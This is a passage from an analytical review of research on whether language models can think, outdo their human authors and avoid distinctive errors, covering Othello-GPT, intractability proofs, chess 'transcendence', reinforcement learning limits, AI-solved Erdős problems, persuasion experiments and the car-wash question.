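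Their examples of failure are now old, and some of the largest improvements since have been in formal reasoning. The way these improvements came about seems to support their view, because developers added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. But that training depends on what the model can already do. In DeepSeek's method, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail, because the rewards are then equal. DeepSeek's model could already solve some competition problems before reinforcement learning began. It may have solved some of them by remembering published solutions, but predicting text had evidently given it enough mathematical skill for the later training to build on.

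### From separate brain areas to a limit on machines

In November 2025 The Verge published an essay by Benjamin Riley, the founder of Cognitive Resonance, a venture that aims to improve understanding of human and artificial thinking. Riley took the work by Fedorenko and colleagues to show that the AI industry is taking the wrong approach. If language is separate from thought in people, he argues, then a model of language is not a model of thought, however large it gets. Landymore's *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says* quotes him describing language models as "simply tools that emulate the communicative function of language". Riley adds that people who lose language can still reason and fall in love, whereas a language model without language has nothing left.

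The pseudonymous writer rollofthedice2, in *The Larger Language Mistake*, argues that the contrast is empty because a brain without neural activity also has nothing left. The more serious objection is that Riley draws a conclusion about what text contains from where the brain does something. Fedorenko and colleagues write that language "reflects" the sophistication of human thought. A reflection must correspond to what it reflects, so, the reply goes, a system that processes the reflection can learn about the original. Similarly, we can learn about what happened underground from a seismograph's trace, even though the instrument stands far from the earthquake and has no rock in it.

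Riley's argument also shifts between two meanings of "language". Fedorenko and colleagues use the word for words and grammar. Developers train language models on text, which also includes algebra, computer programs, chess games and train timetables. Reading a computer program is one of the tasks during which the human language network is inactive. In Nautilus' *Do We Think in Pictures, Words, or… Code?*, Fedorenko says the field's current best guess is that much human thought resembles pieces of computer code. If so, the training text includes many examples of something closer to thought than ordinary sentences are. We can't tell from the human findings how well a language model can learn from those examples.

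To show how much the form of a text can reveal, rollofthedice2 gave Claude Opus 4.5 a parody of a scientific paper in which every content word is "chicken". Claude used the numbers, headings and diagrams to infer that the original subject was probably image or video compression. This is poor evidence because the parody is famous, and Claude may have seen discussions of it during training.

Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning had made a stronger claim in *AI and the Limits of Language*, a 2022 essay in Noema magazine. They wrote that a system trained only on language would never approach human intelligence, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe". Their argument was based on how little language conveys, not on brain areas. Speakers leave out most of what they know because listeners already know it, and much human and animal knowledge was never in words. LeCun and Browning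 concluded that a network trained on words alone would acquire only a shallow understanding, though they granted that it could still be useful.

Riley's example of such knowledge is riding a bicycle. rollofthedice2 agrees that text does not contain the whole experience, but replies that a detailed enough description lets a reader infer what riding involves. Both are partly right. A person who had read everything about cycling would fall off at the first attempt, yet might correctly explain why the bicycle toppled, or design a better one. Text can therefore leave out a skill while containing most of what is needed to reason about it. How much of general intelligence text leaves out has to be judged ability by ability, and studying today's products has become less helpful because many of them also learn from images. LeCun and Browning's "never" is justified only if there is some important mental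 ability that no amount of text could supply, and the bicycle example shows only that text does not supply balance.

### What prediction rewards

If text contains traces of thought, the next question is whether a network learns them when it is trained to predict text. Ilya Sutskever gave the best-known argument that it does. In a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, he imagined a detective novel in which the detective says on the last page, "The culprit is", and the next word is a name. Predicting that name well requires following the plot, because it depends on alibis, motives and timings. A network that has learned only which words tend to go together could not predict it reliably.

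Newport's *When it Comes to AI* summarises a New Yorker essay by James Somers that defines thinking as using a compressed model of the world to predict what will happen. A network has far too few weights to store every text, so it must compress. The most compact way to predict what people write about falling objects may be to represent how objects fall.

The difficulty is how strong the pressure to do this really is. Suppose that the novel has 100,000 tokens and eight equally likely suspects. A network that hasn't solved the crime gives the right name a probability of 1/8, which costs it −ln(1/8), or about 2.08. A network that has solved it pays almost nothing. The saving on that token is large, but over the whole book it comes to

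$$\frac{2.08}{100{,}000} \approx 0.00002$$

per token. Spelling, grammar and the habits of the genre affect nearly every token, so a network gains far more by learning those first. An understanding of the plot also helps with other tokens, and a developer who trains on trillions of them can make even small savings count. Even so, Sutskever's argument is strongest for a perfect predictor. A real network is imperfect and may stop at a set of shortcuts that give good predictions on the texts it usually sees. (Whether even perfect prediction would stop at the level of the writers is a separate question.)

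### Looking for a model of the world

Researchers have tested this on networks trained in small artificial worlds, where they know exactly what a correct world model would be. The classic case is Othello-GPT. Othello is a game on an eight-by-eight board in which players trap and flip each other's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games, with each token naming a square. The network was never shown a board or given the rules, but after training it proposed an illegal move only about 0.01% of the time. To check that it hadn't memorised games, the researchers removed every game with a particular opening from the training data, and the network still handled that opening almost perfectly.

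They then trained probes, which are small separate networks that read information from the main network's internal activity. The probes classified each square as empty, black or white, and were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. But a probe can find information that the main network doesn't use, so the researchers also altered the internal activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for positions that could never arise in a real game. The network was using an internal record of the board, and training it to predict the next token had been enough to produce that record.

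It is less clear how unified that record is. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, traced much of the network's board-tracking to many narrow rules of thumb, each covering a particular pattern of moves. It found no sign of one general procedure for flipping discs.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested coherence directly in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Given a start and a destination, the networks produced legal turns nearly 100% of the time, and their routes usually reached the destination. The possible ways onward from a junction depend on where the taxi is, not on how it got there. Yet the networks often accepted a continuation after one route to a junction and rejected it after another route to the same junction. When the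 researchers reconstructed a street map from a network's behaviour, it contained many impossible streets, some of which would have had to pass over others.

The incoherence hurt performance. When the researchers forced detours in about 1% of moves, the success rate of a network trained on efficient routes fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. A network trained on random journeys did much better. Similarly, a network trained on random Othello games represented the board coherently, while one trained on championship games did not. Experts avoid most of the bad positions that random players stumble into, so their games reveal less about the rules. Human writing is more like the championship games, because people write down what they think is worth saying.

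A second study by Vafa and different co-authors, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), used planets. The researchers simulated millions of solar systems and trained a transformer to continue the orbits, which it did with great accuracy. They then gave it a little further training to predict the force on a planet. If the network had organised its predictions around Newton's law, in which the force between two bodies is

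$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ the distance between them and $G$ a constant, this should have been easy. The forces it predicted were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula to fit them, they found complicated nonsense, and a different formula for each sample of solar systems. Commercial language models did no better at recovering the law when the researchers showed them example forces in a prompt.

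In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict the planets well from the shapes of their orbits, decades before Newton's law. The orbit network could similarly make predictions without the law, because its training rewarded correct positions and never required it to calculate a force. Newton's law is also useful for explaining tides and launching satellites, so training on a wider range of problems might lead a network to learn it where training on orbits alone does not, although these experiments don't show that it would.

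Board games, streets and orbits are simpler than most of what people write about, but a 2026 study in eLife examined models trained on ordinary text. Earlier work, some of it cited by Mahowald and colleagues, had found that models' representations predict activity in the language network, but natural texts make it hard to separate the effect of word choice from the effect of structure. Infobae's *Un estudio con resonancias cerebrales encontró que los chatbots de IA* (2026) reports that James Fodor, Shinsuke Suzuki and Carsten Murawski scanned 30 people as they read 108 specially written English sentences. Many pairs used almost the same words but changed the roles, such as who bites and who is bitten. For each pair, the researchers could compare the similarity of the brain's responses with the similarity of the internal representations in eight transformer models.

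When the vocabulary was nearly identical, the eight models rated the swapped sentences as more alike than people did. *Мозг различает смысл предложений лучше языковых моделей* (2026), a Russian report on the technology site iXBT, gives small correlations with the language areas of the brain on those pairs, about −0.05 for transformers and about +0.07 for a hybrid that combined word meanings with an explicit record of who does what to whom. Over all 5,778 possible pairs, most of which also differed in vocabulary, the transformers better matched people's judgements of similarity.

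The study is weaker evidence about understanding than it may seem. A model represents a sentence as a long list of numbers, and a few of them could record who bit whom while most reflect which words appeared. An overall measure of similarity would then rate the two sentences as nearly identical even though the model could tell them apart. The same report gives a sign of this, since GPT-4 judged the sentences' similarity better when given them directly than the internal representations would have suggested. Fodor and his colleagues show that models give less weight to sentence structure than brains do, at least in the representations they measured. They do not claim that language models fail to understand, and they did not test whether this difference affects chatbots in practice.

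Riley's argument depends on something like the claim that next-token prediction can produce only associations between words, and Othello-GPT is a counterexample to that claim. The taxi and orbit networks show that a network can predict well without having a coherent world model. What a network learns seems to depend on how varied its data are and on whether shortcuts are good enough for its training task, so researchers have to test each ability separately and can't tell from fluent or accurate output alone whether a network has it.

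### A proof that learning to be human-like is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, tried to prove that no practical procedure can learn human-like behaviour from examples, whatever the ability or method of learning. "Practical" here means tractable in the usual computer-science sense, that the time needed to solve a problem grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Trying every program of a given length is intractable because each extra bit doubles the work. There are about $10^{30}$ programs of 100 bits, and a machine testing a billion of them each second would need some 40 trillion years.

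The proof imagines an engineer with every advantage. She can draw as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she likes, each consisting of a situation and something that a person might do in it. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. She has to find a program $A$, no longer than a set limit, that does slightly better than chance. In symbols, it must satisfy

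$$\Pr\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon,$$

where $s$ is a situation, $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, $B_s$ is the set of those that would be human-like in that situation, and $\varepsilon$ is a small margin that must not shrink too fast as situations get longer. If 10 of 1,000 possible replies would be human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and the engineer has to beat 1% by that margin.

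The paper shows that a fast method for this task would also give a fast method for another problem, which theorists already know to be hard. That problem is to decide, from sample inputs and outputs, whether some short program predicts the outputs perfectly or no short program does appreciably better than chance. A fast solution would imply that computers using random numbers could quickly solve every problem whose answers are quick to check, including many scheduling and code-breaking problems that researchers have failed to solve quickly for decades. Almost no computer scientist believes computers can do this. The result depends on the assumption that they can't, which is about as safe as any unproved assumption in the field.

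The proof's weak point is its treatment of the examples. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about how situations and behaviours are distributed. To connect the engineer's task with the hard problem, the proof counts almost any pattern of inputs and outputs as "human behaviour", including patterns devised to resist learning. Real human behaviour is one highly structured pattern, so proving that no method can learn every pattern doesn't settle whether some method can learn this one.

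Without a premise about what people are like, the argument would also rule out things machines can already do. If its subject were "correct names for the animal in a photograph" instead of "human-like replies to a situation", the same steps would show that no machine can practically learn to recognise animals. Machines were able to learn this more than a decade ago because photographs of animals are not arbitrary patterns and the networks had built-in biases that suited images. Guerzhoy says that any proof of this kind must account for the learning system's biases and define "human-like" precisely.

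Van Rooij and colleagues regard existing systems as decoys, which resemble human thinking in places but don't come close to reproducing it. They may be right, but the theorem's standard for success is only slightly better than chance, and language models have met such a standard in five-minute chats with strangers. That doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns how the work required grows as situations get longer, so no single success can contradict it. To apply the theorem to language models, somebody would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard patterns, because the proof only assumes that it may be.

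## Can a system trained on human writing outdo its authors?

Pretraining rewards a network for predicting what people wrote. If there is an imitation ceiling, a network that did this perfectly would write only as well as they do, and copying people could lead to human-level intelligence at most. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* discusses an essay in which David Silver and Richard Sutton hold a moderate version of this view. They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities competently, but think that in many important fields it probably can't produce superhuman intelligence by itself. According to Physics World, Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that giving a machine existing human knowledge leaves open how it could learn to solve problems for itself.

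The answer depends on which authors the system has to outdo. It could outdo the typical author, every individual author, or everything people have achieved together so far. Avoiding careless mistakes might be enough to outdo the typical author. Proving a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades would go beyond what people have achieved together.

### Predicting a text and writing it

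Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, responded to the ceiling argument by saying that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The author picks 89 and 97, multiplies them and writes "8633, 89, 97". A network that reads the line from left to right gets 8633 first and has to factorise it to predict the rest. Factorising is easy when the primes are small. When they are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. To predict those lines reliably, a network would need an ability that nobody has, including the author.

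Yudkowsky also gives more ordinary examples. Scientists write a paper's results section after running the experiment, but a network predicting that section has to guess the results from the description of the experiment. People make mistakes without effort, but predicting which mistake someone will make can be hard, and it helps to know both the right answer and the person's habits. He compares a good predictor to an actress, who can play a character who makes errors without being prone to them herself.

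Several readers who criticised Yudkowsky's reasoning accepted that training keeps rewarding better prediction beyond the human level. They objected that the difficulty of perfect prediction is weak evidence of what a real network learns. One pointed out that some people try to predict lottery numbers, but it doesn't follow that anybody can. Another imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in a strong code. Perfect play is extremely hard because it requires breaking the code, but a program that wins a third of its rounds has learned nothing about codes. Similarly, a language model could always fail to predict lists of large primes and still predict the internet very well on average, because such lists are rare and using the network's capacity on other text improves its predictions more.

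Another objection is that a model might stay near the human level for a long time if it depended mainly on reasoning steps copied from people, even though nothing in its training goal held it there. Developers can compare a model's direct forecast of how a news story will end with the forecast it makes by continuing the reasoning of a person who is thinking the story through. If the written-out reasoning gives better forecasts, then some of the model's best thinking consists of steps copied from people, which work for the model for the same reason they work for people. The reader who raised this objection thought that current models benefit both from these steps and from having absorbed more facts about how stories turn out than any person could hold in mind.

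Yudkowsky's actress also illustrates a practical problem. A network that predicts weak chess players extremely well will play weakly when asked to continue one of their games. Any greater ability it has stays hidden until developers change how they generate text with it or train it further.

### Beating the players in the training data

The simplest such change is to the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model's less likely options appear in its output. If $p_i$ is the model's probability for option $i$, then at temperature $T$ the software draws that option with probability

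$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay as they are, and at lower temperatures the likeliest options gain at the expense of the rest. Suppose that in some chess position the authors of the training games choose the best move 40% of the time and each of six blunders 10% of the time. A perfect copy finds the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 the formula squares each probability, and the best move's share becomes

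$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2 + 6 \times 0.1^2} = \frac{0.16}{0.22} \approx 0.73.$$

At a temperature close to zero, the model always plays the best move, even though its authors chose it less than half the time. This works because their errors are scattered across different moves. Suppose instead that the authors choose the same wrong move 50% of the time, the best move 40% of the time and one other move 10% of the time. The table compares how often the model plays the best move in each case.

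| Temperature | Authors' errors scattered | Half the choices on one wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 29% |
| close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature has the effect of a majority vote, and a majority that shares a mistake will outvote the people who are right.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this using about a billion real chess games from the website Lichess. They trained small transformers to predict the next move as text. One network learned only from players rated up to 1,000, another from those rated up to 1,300 and a third from those rated up to 1,500. The networks were given no board or list of rules. The researchers rated each network by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings.

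At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached about 1,500, well above any player whose games they had learned from. They did not do so at a temperature of 1, and Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, they can't. If every author is equally likely to supply the move in any position, a perfect copy's expected score is the average of the authors' scores, which can't exceed the highest of them. Lowering the temperature of the 1,000-rated network raised its estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per position on average, but the gain was much larger in a few positions, presumably those where a weak player is likely to make a losing mistake.

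The network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. The researchers measured how varied people's moves were in common positions, and found less variety in the data with the higher cutoff. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player often resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random slips, but a 1,500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2,000-rated player who makes them. The stronger players have fewer random errors to remove, and may be held back by gaps in knowledge that nearly all of them share. The method can therefore make a network much stronger than the weak players it copies, but the gains end well below mastery. The best of these networks was still slightly weaker than the lowest Stockfish setting. Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

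### Combining what different authors know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outdo the individual people who wrote its training text. In skill denoising, the model removes their random errors. In skill selection, it gives each question the answer of whoever knows the subject. In skill generalisation, it combines pieces of knowledge from several people to answer a question that none of them could. To test all three, the researchers created a set of linked facts about fictional people and places, wrote training texts as if by imaginary experts who each knew some of the facts, and trained language models on the texts.

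Denoising worked well when the experts' mistakes were independent. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. The experts' wrong answers differed, so the correct answer could be the most common one even when few experts knew it.

Selection can help where many people share a mistake, provided that those who know a subject write more about it. Suppose one person in 50 is a lawyer, and lawyers are right about a point of law 90% of the time and everybody else 20% of the time. If everyone wrote about it equally often, about 21% of the texts would be right. If lawyers wrote 70% of the texts, 69% would be right, and a model sampled at a low temperature would then give the correct answer. Abreu and colleagues found that with enough experts writing mostly about their own areas, a model could answer nearly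 every question even though each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts. On any one point, such a model does no better than the relevant specialist. It outdoes all of them only because it can answer questions on everybody's subject, which is roughly the advantage a chatbot has over a person.

Generalisation was harder. One expert might know which company employs a person, and another might know which city that company is in, but neither can say which city the person's employer is in. The model had learned nearly all the single facts but answered only 34% of these two-step questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it wrote out the intermediate step (the company's name), it answered over 60% correctly. Writing out that step splits the problem into two questions, each of which someone in the training data could answer, so most of the gain came from turning generalisation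 back into selection.

In these results, the model beat every author in its training data, which disproves the version of the imitation ceiling in which a model can be no better than its best author. The results don't disprove a weaker version, in which a model can't exceed its authors' combined knowledge. All the answers in the experiments lay within that knowledge, and Abreu and colleagues say that their scheme does not cover the discovery of new skills.

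### Rewarding answers that no author wrote

Reinforcement learning removes the limit when a program can check answers, because the reward no longer depends on resemblance to human text. In the chess position where half the authors make the same wrong move, a training program that can identify the best move rewards the 40% of attempts that choose it. That move becomes more likely, and the popular mistake becomes less likely. If the best move were one that no author had ever played, the program would still reward it, as long as it appeared among the attempts.

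AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Its networks first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against themselves. A year later, DeepMind showed that human examples were unnecessary for Go. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and random moves, and after three days of playing itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

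Go is an unusually favourable case, however. The rules determine who has won, so checking the result is perfectly reliable and takes almost no computation. A program that plays itself also always faces an opponent of equal strength, so it wins about half its games and there is always something to reward. But a language model working on a hard theorem may never succeed. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is about 1.6%, so the model would rarely learn anything from the problem.

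### New ability, or old ability made reliable?

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already produces occasionally, so it may add no new abilities and just make the model do reliably what it could sometimes do after pretraining. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, investigated this by giving models many attempts at each problem. The share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts is called pass@k. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, a pretrained model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 and no chance of solving the other 20. After reinforcement learning, it always solves 60 and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the pretrained model solves about 4 problems and the reinforcement-trained model solves 60. With 256 attempts, the pretrained model solves practically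 all of its 80, while the reinforcement-trained model still solves only 60.

They found this pattern in real models of up to 32 billion parameters, in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, in some cases by nearly 30 percentage points, but the models they started from caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. During one training run, the score with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the score with 256 attempts fell. Lucky guesses could produce this result in mathematics, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In a set of school word problems, the original model had solved 24 of the 25 hardest by valid reasoning at least once.

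Distillation, a form of imitation in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger model, widened the range of problems that a model could solve in these tests, while reinforcement learning did not. Yue and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement-learning methods they tested stay within the limits of the pretrained model. They don't conclude that this is true of all reinforcement learning, and they leave open whether training at a larger scale would make a difference.

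The replies dispute both the inference and how widely the finding holds. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that rewarding correct answers also encourages correct reasoning. *The Invisible Leash* (2025), which mostly agrees with Yue and colleagues, cites other researchers who think the pattern holds only in subjects that pretraining had covered well. *Ring-Zero* (2026) tracked a trillion-parameter model and found that the share of problems it could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its score with one attempt kept climbing. The model seems to have first widened the range of problems it could solve, then spent a longer period becoming more reliable. But the paper says the newly solved problems drew on patterns that had been "dormant" since pretraining, which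 the other side could cite as support. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that plain reinforcement learning gets no signal from problems on which every attempt fails, even though these most require new reasoning. It argues that training on a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems, can take a model beyond the limits of its pretrained version.

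The dispute partly depends on what counts as an existing ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the earlier model could not have solved the problem even with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this definition would count hardly anything as new, because a language model normally gives every token some tiny probability and would eventually produce any solution. Yue and colleagues note that randomly chosen tokens would too, given an astronomical number of tries. A useful definition needs a limit on the number of attempts.

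With such a limit, greater reliability can amount to new ability. Suppose that a solution takes 100 steps, all of which must be right, and that a pretrained model gets each step right 90% of the time. It will complete the solution about once in 38,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the figure to 99% per step, the model will succeed 37% of the time. It could already do each step, but now it can solve a problem that it almost never solved before. Yue and colleagues mostly used school competition problems and short programs, which depend less on long chains of correct steps than research does.

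### Mathematics that people had not done

By 2026, researchers could directly compare the best models with the best mathematicians. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. *FrontierMath* reports that by the end of 2025, AI systems were solving extremely hard problems that the benchmark's designers had meant only for top human experts.

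The people who wrote those problems knew the answers, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can do more than mathematicians as a group. It would probably show that the model can do more than any one of them, because few specialists could solve such problems outside their own field. To test whether a system can outdo the whole group, researchers need problems that nobody has solved.

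In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reported that an internal version of Astra, its next major model family, had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science on which people had made no progress for at least a decade, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*. OpenAI supplied proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters, and none of the ten results had been peer reviewed. An earlier claim also gave reason for caution. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive said that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found solutions that people had already published.

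OpenAI also chose which results to announce, and nobody outside the company knows how many problems the model failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tried to correct for this. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems. From the 652 still open in August 2026, he selected 68 that seemed especially difficult and interesting. A person who solved one could expect to publish the solution in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, with $300 of computing, 72 hours of working time and no internet access.

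Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture in 15 hours for $218 and proved another in 16 hours for $247. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, its total rose to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. Astra solved the original two on every attempt. Two of the others each took three attempts to solve once, and 172 attempts across most of the remaining problems produced no solutions.

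The score probably understates how much mathematics the model can do, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another Erdős problem, on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, with an 18-page proof. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the 18-page version cited. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) treats that solution as an "existence proof" that AI can contribute significantly to research.

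The number of solved problems then rose quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or machines had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, many of them through a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs that month.

Still, these results are superhuman only in a limited sense. Epoch AI gives no score for mathematicians working under the same conditions, but very few people could settle even one such problem in three days. Over longer periods, mathematicians have solved hundreds of Erdős's problems, so the models are doing what the best human researchers do, only faster and on a growing number of questions. So far, they fail at most of the hard ones. It is also unclear how much sustained effort people had put into each problem.

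The results are more damaging to the idea of an imitation ceiling. Systems that started by copying human text have proved statements that no author of that text had proved. Reinforcement learning may have given them this ability, in which case the ceiling does not bind systems trained that way. Or it may only have drawn out an ability that the network had already gained from pretraining on human writing, and that went beyond what the writers had achieved. The software around the network may also have contributed, since it let the model try, check and revise for hours. A system built on human writing would still have outdone its authors, but only with the help of a reliable check.

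### Persuasion, where nothing checks the answer

No program can certify that an argument will change somebody's mind, so persuasion is a useful test of whether models can outdo people without such a check. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI model for a median of about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in agreement with the change after a chat unrelated to politics.

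The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the shift in opinion in percentage points.

| Persuaders | Shift they achieved | Lead of the AI models over them |
|---|---|---|
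| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the models' average. In the fourth experiment, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

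By these results the models are superhuman persuaders, but their advantage came from producing more text, faster. A debater's message averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while a model's averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. When the researchers held a model to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation (about 37 for an unrestricted model and 12 for a restricted one) predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. So at equal speed and length the models performed at the level of human experts, arguing about as well as some of the best debaters in the world.

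Speed still counts as ability if we measure what a system gets done. A campaign that wanted to change minds by text message would do better with the model, whatever the reason. But unlike the new proofs in mathematics, this success gives no sign that the models have found arguments that a skilled person could not have thought of. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers in writing, which suits a language model better than talking on a doorstep. Most of the effect had also worn off five to ten months later. Among the people whom Hackenburg and colleagues could reach again, the shift in opinion produced by the models had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by the human persuaders had become too small to detect. In the donation experiment, neither the canvassers nor the model had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving after four and a half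 months.

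## Which errors do language models make that people rarely make?

In 2026, models that could prove open mathematical conjectures also advised people to leave the car at home when going to a car wash. People who argue that the jump is large see such errors as signs that models lack important abilities. The strength of this evidence depends on what causes the errors and whether newer models still make them.

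### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that all four (Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral) told him to walk. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

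Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service, asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car, and to give a reason. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 11 gave the correct answer, "drive", on the first attempt. Opper then asked every model ten more times. Five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, and 33 models were never right. The models that chose "walk" nearly always gave the reason that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel.

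Some of the right answers were no better reasoned than the wrong ones. Perplexity's Sonar correctly recommended driving, but on the grounds that walking burns calories, producing food causes pollution, and driving 50 metres is therefore cleaner. In ten further attempts, it produced the same argument but recommended walking each time.

Opper also had a survey company, Rapidata, put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said "drive". More than a quarter of people therefore made the mistake that had seemed so unlike a person's. They had two buttons to press and didn't have to give a reason, so many may have answered without thinking. In a later study, trained raters earning $35 an hour gave the right answer about 96% of the time to a range of questions with similar hidden requirements. The 71.5% probably says as much about attention as about understanding. (Whether people and models stumble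 on the same problems is a separate question, though *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that models' scores help to predict which everyday reasoning problems people get wrong.)

The models that failed had the relevant knowledge. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times, with the distance changed to 100 metres, and it said "walk" every time. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if the user was walking, it corrected itself in 19 of the 20 cases. Jo acknowledges that this follow-up practically gives the answer away. A less leading instruction, to write out the situation and the task before answering, produced 17 right answers out of 20. Telling the model that the car was parked in the driveway, along with other facts about the user, produced only six. In all 17 successes, the model had first written that the task was to get the car to the car wash, and those words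 influenced the rest of its response.

However, the remedy did not work reliably. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) gave the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same instruction by itself and got 100 right answers out of 100. When the instruction was inside the long prompt of a working product, the model was right between 0% and 30% of the time.

### How the hidden constraint affects the answer

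Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, looked for the cause by varying the distance. They used seven models with publicly available weights, which let them read off the probability of each answer directly. For each prompt they calculated

$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive}),$$

which is positive when the model favours walking. They did this for 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres, once with a car wash as the destination and once with a coffee shop. For coffee, it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. For a car wash, distance is irrelevant, so a model that understood the problem would have a negative $s$ throughout.

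All seven models behaved as if distance mattered. The car-wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee curve but lay below it by a roughly constant amount. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | $s$ for coffee at 10 m | $s$ for car wash at 10 m | Shortest distance at which it says drive for coffee | Shortest distance at which it says drive to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
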